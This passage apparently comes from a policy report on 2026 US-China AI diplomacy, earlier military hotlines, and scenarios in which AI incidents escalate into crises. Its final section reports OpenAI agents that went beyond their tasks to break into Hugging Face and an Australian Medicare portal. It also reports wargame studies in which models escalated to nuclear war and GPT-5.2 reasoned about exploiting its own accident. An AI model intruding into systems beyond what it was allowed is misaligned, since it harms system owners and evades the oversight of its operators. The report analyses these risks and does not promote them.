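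After the eight numbered items, China's list ended with a commitment that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The Korea Times does not mention the memorandum in its account of the American fact sheet. Xinhua did not connect the memorandum with AI, but such an agreement might cover a military AI accident.

In the following days both governments explained what they wanted from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the United States was committed to diplomacy on super intelligence but that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes his statement and reports that Washington had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. A two-country dialogue lets the Trump administration discuss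 risks with China without accepting the UN-centered framework that Beijing had called for in Geneva.

Beijing welcomed the dialogue on September 28, calling it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 10, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue so far in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York nonprofit. He said it was meant to protect both countries from the technology's risks and to prevent misunderstandings between them. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that the governments were also setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. More than six weeks after the summit,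 Bessent was still describing the channel as a work in progress.

He also said the United States expected to raise two subjects: checks on advanced systems before their release, and human authority over consequential decisions. EconoTimes notes that China had listed neither in its public summary. They are best read as an American agenda, since nothing Beijing has published shows that it has agreed to discuss them, let alone act on them.

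Bessent's description of the channel had shifted slightly since New York. In September he had spoken of incidents that could threaten national security. In November he spoke of each government warning the other about serious incidents involving its own models. The second version makes it clearer who should send the warning, but leaves out attacks by criminals using the other country's model or a model that anybody can download. Both versions come from short remarks, however, and negotiators may have had something more precise.

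Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, when China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

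### The commitments so far

The table lists what officials from either country have publicly said the two governments agreed on in 2026. Only three of the eight entries appear in texts from both governments, and all three date from September.

| Commitment | Wording | Who stated it | Published by both? | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI (May) | Agreed "to hold dialogue between the two governments" | Bessent, then China's Foreign Ministry | No; the White House left it out of its fact sheet | Date, level and agenda |
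| AI Dialogue (September) | "To exchange views on risks and benefits" of SI (US) or AI (China) | White House and Xinhua | Yes | Who leads it, how often it meets, and whether SI and AI cover the same systems |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" (US); "in November 2026" (China) | White House and Xinhua | Yes, with different timing | Exact date, place and participants |
| Incident channel | "A bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents (US) or AI incidents (China) | White House and Xinhua | Yes | What counts as an incident, who runs the channel, and what follows a warning |
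| Use of the term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | White House | No; China's text says "AI" | The term's legal meaning |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | To conclude it "as soon as possible" | Xinhua | Confirmed only in the Chinese text | Date, contents and whether it covers AI |
| Joint guardrails (November) | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump | No; China spoke of human control | What they are |
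| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Humans should always be involved when the military uses AI | Bessent | No | Which decisions, and what involvement means |

Even the three shared commitments require very little. A government could meet the first two by sending officials to one meeting to listen. The third, an incident channel, requires more because someone has to build and staff it, but neither text sets a deadline for that or obliges either government to send a warning once the channel exists.

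### Where things stood in December 2026

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. EconoTimes reported on November 17, the day before the APEC leaders' meeting opened, that the governments had not announced a separate date for it. No public report through early December confirms that officials held a session of the AI Dialogue after that.

The conversation between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen may have been the promised exchange. The Korea Times had interpreted the White House's wording in September as a reference to that meeting, and the New York session had also been part of a larger event. If so, both governments held the exchange when they said they would. But with a long agenda, the two presidents are very unlikely to have settled who should answer an alert or how serious an incident must be to justify one. Officials may also have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, so the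 lack of a report is only weak evidence that no such meeting took place.

The incident channel was probably not operating. On November 10, Bessent was still talking about setting it up, and no public report since then describes a test, a first message or a named contact point on either side. He had promoted the idea since September, and a working channel would have been an easy success for both leaders to announce in Shenzhen. The two governments could have connected it quietly, and they would have good reason to keep some details secret. Without a working channel, an American official who needed to warn Beijing about an AI incident would have to go through an embassy, an existing military line or Bessent's own contacts with He.

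## Have earlier US-China hotlines worked?

The United States and China have a secure phone line between their presidents, another between their defense ministries, and several agreements on military safety. They have used the lines for routine business and, at least twice, to calm serious fears. But in most of their crises since 1998, Chinese officials ignored or refused American calls when tension was highest. Lim and Kok called this record "patchy" and found it unclear how the proposed AI alert system would improve on it.

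### The Cold War comparison

American officials learned what to expect from a hotline by using one with the Soviet Union. The Washington-Moscow line, set up in 1963, carried typed messages, which gave recipients time to translate and think. It later moved to satellite, fax and email, and technicians on both sides test it every hour, according to *Was There Really a Red Telephone Hotline During the Cold War*.

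Leaders have used the Washington-Moscow hotline sparingly. In June 1967, when the two governments were backing opposite sides in the Arab-Israeli war, they exchanged 20 messages, as Miller (2020) recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines*. According to Simon and Simon's *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War*, Moscow started most of the exchanges. President Lyndon Johnson tried to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Washington was also pressing Israel to stop. On June 10 Kosygin answered that unless the fighting ended within hours, Soviet military action might bring the two countries into a clash. Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis passed, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

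Some later messages were also meant to threaten or apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote of using the line to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow during the India-Pakistan war of 1971, and Jimmy Carter claimed to have used it to send the toughest message of his presidency after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The hotline did not always calm things down, but the sender could count on someone in Moscow to receive and read the message. American officials have not been able to assume that with China.

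The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more everyday danger, as American and Soviet ships had been bumping each other and their aircraft had been passing too close. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement requires the two navies to take steps to avoid collisions, to stay out of each other's formations and to keep surveillance ships at a safe distance. Officers from both navies also meet every year to review the past year's encounters.

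Winkler (2016) writes in *Trust Began with a Lie* that incidents fell substantially in the first decade of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when the Soviet navy harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage of a Korean airliner that the Soviet Union had shot down. The US Navy protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped. At the next annual review, an American admiral found the Soviet officers eager to repair the damage. Another member of the American delegation thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement partly for the status it gained from dealing directly with the US Navy.

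The meetings continued after the Cold War, and the two navies held one in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Close encounters also continued. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea* refers to more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies.

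The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers carry by far the most traffic. Washington and Moscow agreed to set them up in September 1987 and opened them the following April. Their staff exchange the notices that arms control agreements require, such as those about missile launches, weapons movements and exercises. The two countries exchanged 1,800 messages in 1988, and by 1997 the American center was handling 15,000 notifications a year under 20 agreements, some of them multilateral, according to FAS's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. Diplomats, civil servants and technicians staff the American center around the clock, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). They do not need a president's approval for each message because the agreements specify what to send.

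On September 11, 2001, the United States used this routine link in an emergency, after the attack on the Pentagon cut normal military communications with Russia just as American forces were going on higher alert. The center sent Moscow a message that the alert was "not directed at Russia", Time magazine reported in 2023. That year Russia suspended New START and stopped sending most of its notices, which had numbered more than 1,000 a year. But it kept staffing its center and giving notice of ballistic missile launches. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) treats the 1988 agreement on launch notices as a model of technical cooperation that can survive extreme political tension. A more ambitious plan, for a joint center to exchange launch data, failed because of mistrust and disputes over missile defense.

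### What the United States and China set up

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) covers most of the hotlines between the United States and China, and *A Crisis in Communication* (Chen, 2023) covers another for incidents in space.

| Mechanism | Agreed | What it provides | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMCA | January 1998 | Meetings on safety at sea and in the air | Held in most years, with several cancellations |
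| Leaders' line | April 1998 | Secure calls between the presidents | A 1998 call about Pakistan's nuclear tests |
| Defense Telephone Link | February 2008 | Encrypted calls between senior defense officials, with video added in 2015 | Disaster relief, routine calls and reassurance in 2020 |
| Memorandum on notification of major military activities | 2014 | Notice of policy changes and invitations to observe exercises | Mostly routine exchanges |
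| Memorandum on rules of behavior | 2014, with rules for aircraft added in 2015 | Safety rules for ships and aircraft that meet | Discussed at MMCA meetings |
| Space hotline | 2015 | Contact about problems in orbit | No well-known use in a crisis |
| Cyber hotline | 2015, set up in 2016 | Contact about cybercrime and related issues | No well-known use in a crisis |

Several of these mechanisms do less than their names suggest. The MMCA committed the two militaries only to hold meetings. It contained no procedure for communicating during a crisis, and *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014) describes it as an agreement "to talk about talking". The two navies took eight years to arrange their first joint exercise under it, a search-and-rescue drill in 2006. In 2007 China refused to hold the annual meeting to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

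To use the Defense Telephone Link, one capital must ask the other for a call between named officials, and the other has at least 48 hours to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023). The agreement allows a faster reply. The United States formally proposed the link in February 2004, and China signed four years later. Kan reports that the Chinese military did not agree to use it properly until May 2011.

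The 2014 rules of behavior went further than the MMCA. They banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or fire-control radar at the other side, a rule negotiators took from the Incidents at Sea Agreement. In 2012 China had blocked a regional code for ships that meet unexpectedly, but in April 2014 it joined other Pacific navies in approving the code at a meeting it hosted in Qingdao. Chinese officers were therefore willing to accept safety rules, but neither the code nor the memoranda set a deadline for answering calls.

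### The crises

The leaders' line had existed for just over a year when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on May 7, 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia. The bombing killed three Chinese journalists. Washington called it an accident, but President Jiang Zemin would not take Bill Clinton's call for several days and suspended military contacts. The two presidents spoke on May 14.

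After a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island on April 1, 2001, China's Foreign Ministry and military did not answer or return calls from the American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher. Contacts had looked healthier than they had two years earlier, and The Christian Science Monitor's *More angst between China, US* quoted the China specialist David Shambaugh as saying that "pretty much all the channels" for defusing the crisis were in place. Prueher, a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, also had the telephone numbers. On a visit to China in 1997, he had told a Chinese officer that he had wished for the officer's number during the Taiwan Strait crisis.

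A US Navy EP-3 and a Chinese fighter collided at 9:07 a.m. on April 1, 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan 26 minutes later with 24 people on board. US Ambassador Joseph Prueher waited about 12 hours to meet Foreign Ministry officials, according to the American Foreign Policy Council. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) records that China made its first public announcement about 13 hours after the collision. An American general first saw the crew around midnight on April 3. China held them for 11 days.

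The meeting and the announcement came so close together that Chinese leaders had probably settled their position by that evening. Chinese officials then met Prueher repeatedly. Communication in 2001 failed during the first half day, when an explanation from the crew's commanders or from the Chinese airfield might have helped most. The two governments then negotiated the crew's release through ambassadors and letters between senior officials. A letter from Secretary of State Colin Powell on April 4 seems to have been the turning point.

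The Defense Telephone Link did little to change this. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, told Fortune that the Americans called and "it just rang". Military officials from the two countries did not speak until about 24 hours later. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said at the time that he had not used the hotline, so the unanswered call was probably at a lower level or on another line. In December 2016, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged American radio requests to return it, and then ignored them. Freeman and McFarland found no sign that anyone used the defense link.

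China's broadest suspension followed House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan on August 2 and 3, 2022. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, could not reach their Chinese counterparts. On August 5 Beijing cancelled talks between regional commanders, a defense policy dialogue and the MMCA meetings. These channels were meant to prevent accidents, and China shut them while its forces were holding large exercises around Taiwan.

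By contrast, Chinese officials explained their silence after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours of the shootdown on February 4, 2023, Austin asked for a call, but the Pentagon said that Defense Minister Wei Fenghe declined. On February 9 China's Defense Ministry said it had refused because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". Chen points out that American diplomats had also met silence while the balloon was still in the air, and that Beijing then shared information slowly, apparently because it thought the matter unimportant. Washington also withdrew from talks, cancelling a visit to Beijing by Secretary of State Antony Blinken.

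### The calls China took

Chinese officials have answered calls about less hostile subjects. In 1998 Clinton used the leaders' line to ask Jiang to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. The first operational call on the Defense Telephone Link, in May 2008, concerned two American aircraft bringing earthquake relief to Sichuan. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, said Chinese staff also answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. He said that when a call was more sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and nothing happened.

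The strongest evidence that a US-China line can work in a crisis comes from 2020 and 2021. Chinese officials feared that Trump might start a military confrontation before the November 2020 election. Milley used the defense link that fall to tell General Li Zuocheng, his Chinese counterpart, that no attack was coming. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, he spoke with Li again for over an hour and told him that the American government was stable and would not strike China.

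These calls involved a possible war, and Li took both. Yet between them, in December 2020, Chinese officers skipped an MMCA meeting, a routine discussion of safety, because of a dispute over its agenda. Freeman and McFarland also partly credit the 2020 call to Track 2 contacts, who had told the Pentagon how worried the Chinese were. Without them, Milley might not have known he needed to call.

### Reopening after Woodside

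At the Woodside summit in November 2023, Xi agreed to reopen the military channels he had closed after Pelosi's visit. China's Defense Ministry confirmed the commitment on November 30. The countries' top military officers spoke by video on December 21, and MMCA talks resumed in Honolulu in April 2024. That month Austin also spoke with China's new defense minister, Dong Jun. China suspended the nuclear arms control talks that July but, unlike in 2022, left the military channels open.

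The contacts continued after the change of administration in Washington. The two militaries held MMCA talks in Shanghai in April 2025 and in Hawaii that November. Early in November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dong and announced that the two countries would "set up military-to-military channels" to prevent and calm conflicts. Freeman and McFarland called this announcement a ritual, because American officials had been making similar ones for decades.

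The military memorandum that China announced in September 2026 would follow 28 years of similar agreements. It suggests that neither military considers the existing arrangements sufficient, although it could also reflect a wish for something positive to announce at a summit. The resumed meetings show that the channels are open in ordinary times, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen after another collision, because China had also held regular talks before it stopped answering in 2001 and 2022.

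### Why Beijing does not answer

Part of the explanation is how China makes decisions. An American commander often has authority to speak with a foreign counterpart as events unfold. Freeman and McFarland write that a Chinese officer who did so without instructions could be accused of foreign influence, so officials wait until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

*Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (Tang, 2009) gives an unusual inside account of China's response, written by Tang Jiaxuan, who was foreign minister at the time. Tang was in an airport lounge in Nice when China's ambassador to France told him about the incident. Back in Beijing on April 3, he learned that "the Center", meaning the top Communist Party leadership, had already issued directions on the overall approach and the tactics. The next day, as President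 Jiang Zemin left for Latin America, he put Vice President Hu Jintao in charge and told Tang to carry out the leadership's instructions.

Tang also recalls that a Foreign Ministry official "hurriedly" met Prueher on the day of the collision to protest. This fits with the 12-hour wait, which would have put the meeting that evening. Prueher wanted access to the crew and their quick release from such a meeting, while Tang wanted Washington to accept responsibility. Tang told Prueher that the collision was not a technical problem but "an important political and diplomatic matter". A hotline could have delivered both men's messages faster without bringing their positions closer.

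China has also refused contact as a protest, so slow decisions cannot explain every failure. In 2023 its Defense Ministry attributed its refusal to the American shootdown, not to a need for more time. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, complained that China opened and closed channels to show pleasure or displeasure. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) traces the habit to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996. The United States has cut contacts as well. It suspended military exchanges after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989 and restricted them after the 2001 collision. But during crises, Washington has usually been the side trying to make contact.

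Silence may also help China bargain. According to Chen, a 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military text, advises using crises China cannot avoid for political ends. A leader who follows that advice may see an early call as giving up the initiative, especially if he thinks the United States caused the crisis. Uncertainty about China's next move is useful to him, and a frank phone call would reduce it.

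China's deepest objection is that rules for making American surveillance flights safer can look like permission for the flights to continue. American ships and aircraft regularly gather intelligence near China, often inside its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The United States considers these waters open to foreign militaries, while China claims the right to restrict such activity. Freeman and McFarland describe the Chinese view of hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders," meaning that the Americans will take more risks if they feel protected from the consequences.

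Chinese officers expressed a version of this at an MMCA meeting in Honolulu in October 2010. When the Americans raised several dangerous encounters, the Chinese replied that any risk came from American operations, so another collision could only be the Americans' fault. This position has weakened somewhat since China's navy began operating farther from home, because a navy that spies in other countries' economic zones has more use for common safety rules. In 2014, China sent an intelligence ship into the American zone off Hawaii during an exercise that Chinese ships had joined as guests.

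Chinese scholars put more emphasis on the imbalance of power. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, while China is weaker than the United States and cannot risk being as open when it negotiates crisis mechanisms. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University adds, in Freeman and McFarland's summary, that China prioritizes secrecy and building forces that could strike back after a nuclear attack. Chen Zhou, a researcher at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, said in 2011 that Western militaries see transparency as the way to build trust, whereas the Chinese military wants trust first.

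This reasoning makes sense for secrecy about weapons, but less so for silence after an accident, because an official can take a call without revealing where the missiles are. Hu's point also implies that China should become more willing to talk as its forces grow, but Chinese officials still refused to talk in 2022 and 2023, when China was far stronger than in 2001.

Another Chinese argument is that Americans idealize their Cold War agreements. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, which offers a Chinese perspective on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, concludes that the agreement only changed the form of the tension between Washington and Moscow, without easing it. Both governments wanted fewer incidents, but mainly on terms that suited their other military aims. The criticism is fair, although fewer collisions were worth having even if the rivalry continued.

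### When the lines worked

Comparison with the US-Soviet hotline makes China look less responsive than it should. The best-known US-Soviet hotline messages concerned other countries' wars or the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Clinton's successful 1998 call to China about Pakistan also concerned a third country. China's worst failures to answer came after the United States had bombed its embassy, lost a plane in a collision that killed a Chinese pilot, or shot down its balloon. Nobody knows how quickly Kosygin would have answered Johnson after a similar incident.

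Privacy seems to have helped the Soviet and American navies deal with dangerous encounters. When one navy's crew or pilot behaved dangerously, the other navy could complain privately through an attaché, and the two would discuss it at their annual review. In a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler cites an American diplomat who heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish him. A Chinese admiral would find it much harder to do the same today because the Pentagon releases video of close encounters to the press.

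Winkler also thinks the Incidents at Sea Agreement carried more weight because its signers acted for their whole governments, while China's agreements with the Pentagon bind only its Defense Ministry. That may help explain why Chinese leaders cancel MMCA talks so readily, but higher-level backing doesn't guarantee that China will talk. Both presidents backed the leaders' hotline, and Jiang still left Clinton waiting in 1999.

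The content of the message mattered more. Chinese officials talked when a call offered something they wanted, such as disaster relief or an assurance that no attack was coming, and when answering required no concession. They were least willing to talk when they blamed the caller and were still deciding what to demand. Li's hour-long conversation with Milley shows a senior Chinese officer can speak at length in a tense moment, but the defense link's request procedure probably gave him time to get permission first.

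Regular contact helps too, though less than its supporters sometimes suggest. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest drawing on the MMCA as a precedent for AI. Its meetings have resumed after every break, but Prueher's calls in 2001 and Austin's in 2022 still went unanswered. The most durable communication has been the standard written notices that Washington and Moscow send through their risk reduction centers. Officers on duty can send these without asking their leaders whether relations are good enough.

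If the United States warned China that an American AI model had broken into Chinese computers, Beijing would urgently need the information, but it would come from the government Beijing was about to blame. No earlier call combined those two conditions in quite that way. The closest precedents, the Belgrade embassy bombing and the 2001 aircraft collision, suggest that Washington would have to deliver the warning without waiting for a senior Chinese official to agree to talk.

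## How could an AI incident become a US-China crisis?

An AI incident is most likely to cause a crisis if one government mistakes an accident, or an attack by a third party, for a deliberate attack by the other government. According to AI Safety in China, Xiao gave this warning in May 2026, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing. Investigators already need time to work out who was behind a hack or why a missile went astray. With AI, they also have to consider whether a system took a series of harmful steps that no person chose.

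A crisis could also start without an accident if one government feared that the other was about to gain a decisive lead. The table covers that possibility and four kinds of incident.

| Route to a crisis | What the injured side sees | What it cannot know in the first hours | What a message could clarify |
|---|---|---|---|
| An uncrewed vehicle or weapon acts unexpectedly | A drone or boat closing on its forces, or a collision | Whether a commander ordered it or the software failed | That nobody ordered it, and whether more vehicles are coming |
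| An AI agent breaks into foreign systems | An intruder using servers in the other country | Who runs the agent and where else it has been | Whose model it is, what it reached and whether it has stopped |
| A non-state group attacks with AI | A blackout or other damage, perhaps caused by the rival's model | Whether the rival's government ordered the attack or knew of it | A denial, with evidence that helps to trace the attackers |
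| A faulty warning or recommendation reaches commanders | The rival's forces going on alert for no visible reason | That the rival is reacting to an error | That no attack is under way, and why forces are moving |
| Fear of a decisive lead | Signs of fast progress, such as new data centers or sudden secrecy | What the rival's unreleased models can do | Very little, because a promise of restraint is hard to check |

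Other AI incidents would develop more slowly. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants in which an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic. In such a pandemic, governments would also argue about blame, but over weeks or months.

### Agents that break into foreign systems

The two intrusions by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 became public at very different speeds. By July 20, Hugging Face had publicly confirmed that an AI agent had attacked it (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*). The company did not know whose agent it was. On July 22, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported OpenAI's admission that the agent was its own. Eight days later, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi,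 2026) reported that the agent had also accessed four other public services.

The Australian incident took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister released in November. The agent retrieved non-public data from the Medicare statistics portal early on June 19, while researching medical spending. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of "billions" of test and training runs, but did not tell Australia until September 10. It sent its warning to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

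Australian officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on September 22, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach two days later. He said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" and that the company had taken "way too long" to report it. The government closed the portal and opened an inquiry, which will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies missed the intrusion. It also plans an AI safety law for 2027.

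Albanese directed his complaint at the company, which was easier for an American ally that had lost nothing very sensitive than it would be for China. American intelligence agencies break into Chinese computers, and a statement from OpenAI could not rule out that one of them had used its model. Americans would be suspicious of China too. Stella Biderman, who heads the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, told The Washington Post that people would have treated the Hugging Face intrusion as "an act of cyberwarfare" if the model had been Chinese.

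OpenAI does not appear to have known about the Medicare intrusion for almost two months after it happened, so it probably could not have warned anyone during that time. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's systems instead, and Chinese officials had found the intrusion in July and asked Washington for an explanation, American officials would probably have denied any involvement in good faith. After OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August, a correction from Washington would have looked like an admission that the denial had been a lie.

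### Attacks by someone else

Criminals and terrorists could use AI to do damage that officials associate with governments. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people in hacking operations. The US government sees this as a problem it shares with China. In May, Bessent said the two countries' planned talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors.

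In *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, published in NonZero after the Hugging Face intrusion, the writer Robert Wright describes how such an attack could lead to war. In his scenario, a small group uses an AI agent to black out part of the United States. American hawks blame China on circumstantial evidence, and a president who believes them orders an attack on Chinese power grids. China retaliates, and the two sides move from hacking to missiles. Wright does not think this is likely in the next year or two, but he thinks the risk is high enough to justify trying to reduce it.

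Shashank Joshi of The Economist replied that the United States was unlikely to blame China wrongly for such an attack, and that retaliation for cyberattacks is usually limited. Wright answered that Joshi was assuming competent intelligence agencies and a president who listens to them. The record so far supports Joshi, since governments have mostly responded to even very large hacks with sanctions, indictments and hacks of their own. But those hacks mostly involved theft or temporary disruption, and a long blackout that killed people would put a president under far more pressure to act before investigators had finished.

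*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises at RAND, an American research organization, that show how much the response would depend on identifying who was responsible. Players took the roles of senior US officials advising the president on a massive cyberattack, at first without knowing who was behind it. About a week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computers around the world. The researchers ran the two-hour exercise four times, with 10 to 16 players each time.

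The players wanted "mutually incompatible" responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. They also doubted that the government could identify the attacker quickly, partly because the owners of the affected networks would hold much of the evidence. The players represented only the American side, so the exercise cannot show how Beijing would have reacted to an accusation. Four short sessions are also weak evidence of how often real officials would blame the wrong culprit.

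Attribution would be even harder if the model were connected to a government. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France with a scenario in which criminals exploited a fictional government-backed model. Evidence that such a model was used in an attack would point toward the government that backed it, even if that government had no role.

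If the attackers used a model that runs on a company's servers, Washington or Beijing could support a denial with records of who had used it, but such records may not exist for an open-weight model.

### Uncrewed vehicles and weapons

Drones and uncrewed boats and submarines already operate in waters where the two militaries meet. Versions with more autonomy could misidentify a ship, continue a mission after losing contact with their operators, or respond badly to a maneuver their designers had not foreseen. The other side would see a vehicle heading toward its forces and might have only minutes to decide whether to shoot. A message would probably come too late to prevent the shot, but it could still affect the next decision.

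The lack of a crew could make a drone collision harder to explain, because there would be nobody to interview and the owner might need to recover the vehicle to learn why it turned. But it could also make the dispute easier to resolve, because there would be no captured crew to bargain over, as there was in 2001, and perhaps no dead pilot. China returned the US underwater drone it seized in 2016 within a week.

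Some of the closest experimental evidence comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then separately chose an action from a scale of surrender to all-out nuclear war.

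The program running the games occasionally caused an accident by replacing a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew it was a mistake, and the opponent had to guess the intent. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. The models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its accident had opened a "madman" window, because its opponent might now believe it would escalate unpredictably. Human leaders could also be tempted to leave a rival guessing after an accident, so the side at fault may not always want to explain itself.

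Three players reached all-out nuclear war, two of them through accidents. One of those two had already chosen to issue a final nuclear warning, and the other, in a separate game, had chosen to expand a nuclear campaign, before the program pushed them further. Accidents were therefore most dangerous when players were already close to disaster.

Payne's 86 percent does not estimate how often real drones will malfunction, because he set the accident rate himself. His players also could not examine wreckage or consult allies, which a real government would do.

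### Faulty warnings and recommendations

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. AI could make such false alarms more dangerous by combining weak signals into a confident warning, or by recommending a response before anyone has questioned the warning. The presidents' 2024 pledge leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons with people, but they may still rely on an AI system's account of what is happening.

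*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the fullest test of such advice. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises in which a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The researchers varied the country and the wording to turn these into 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, producing about 380,000 answers.

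In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 percent of the time, and almost all of these choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

The models' inconsistency may be a bigger problem for commanders than their average level of aggression. All five answers to the same escalation prompt matched only 43 percent of the time. An officer could therefore get different advice by asking again about the same facts, but would not know this after asking only once.

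The researchers shuffled the options each time and left some randomness in the models' answers, so a military system with tighter settings might be more consistent. They also had no correct answers to grade against, so a high rate of nuclear threats shows what a model tends to recommend, but not that the recommendation was wrong.

The results of other simulations also depend heavily on their design. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game where two invented countries compete for a resource and only one has nuclear weapons. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change, but the result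 suggests that a model can look cautious in one test and behave very differently under time pressure.

These studies build on two from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had five models each play eight countries over 14 simulated days, and every model was prone to sudden escalation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than human experts in a US-China wargame. The newer evidence is less uniform. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six models with people in a simulated Taiwan crisis. Playing the United States in the first round, Claude and Gemini chose the same security measure as the human participant, which was to send ships through the Taiwan Strait. Mistral and Qwen chose military exercises with allies.

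None of these simulations reproduces a command center, where officers could check a model's advice against other sources and reject it. They are most useful as warnings about particular weaknesses. A military would need to test its own system with its own officers.

An enemy could also cause bad advice on purpose. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in which an AI agent playing China first disrupted the contractors that supply the US military, then corrupted the data that American logistics software relied on. Commanders who noticed a strange recommendation during a crisis might not know whether a software fault or sabotage had caused it.

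A government reacting to a false warning could ask its rival whether an attack was under way, but it would expect the rival to say "no" whether or not one was. It might do more good by explaining to the rival why it had put its own forces on alert, as the United States did with Moscow on September 11, 2001.

### Fear of a decisive lead

If one country believed that its rival would soon have AI that could disable its defenses or run a military far better than people could, it might attack or sabotage the rival's data centers while it still had the chance. Officials would have to guess how soon the rival would have such AI, because companies may not have released their most capable models.

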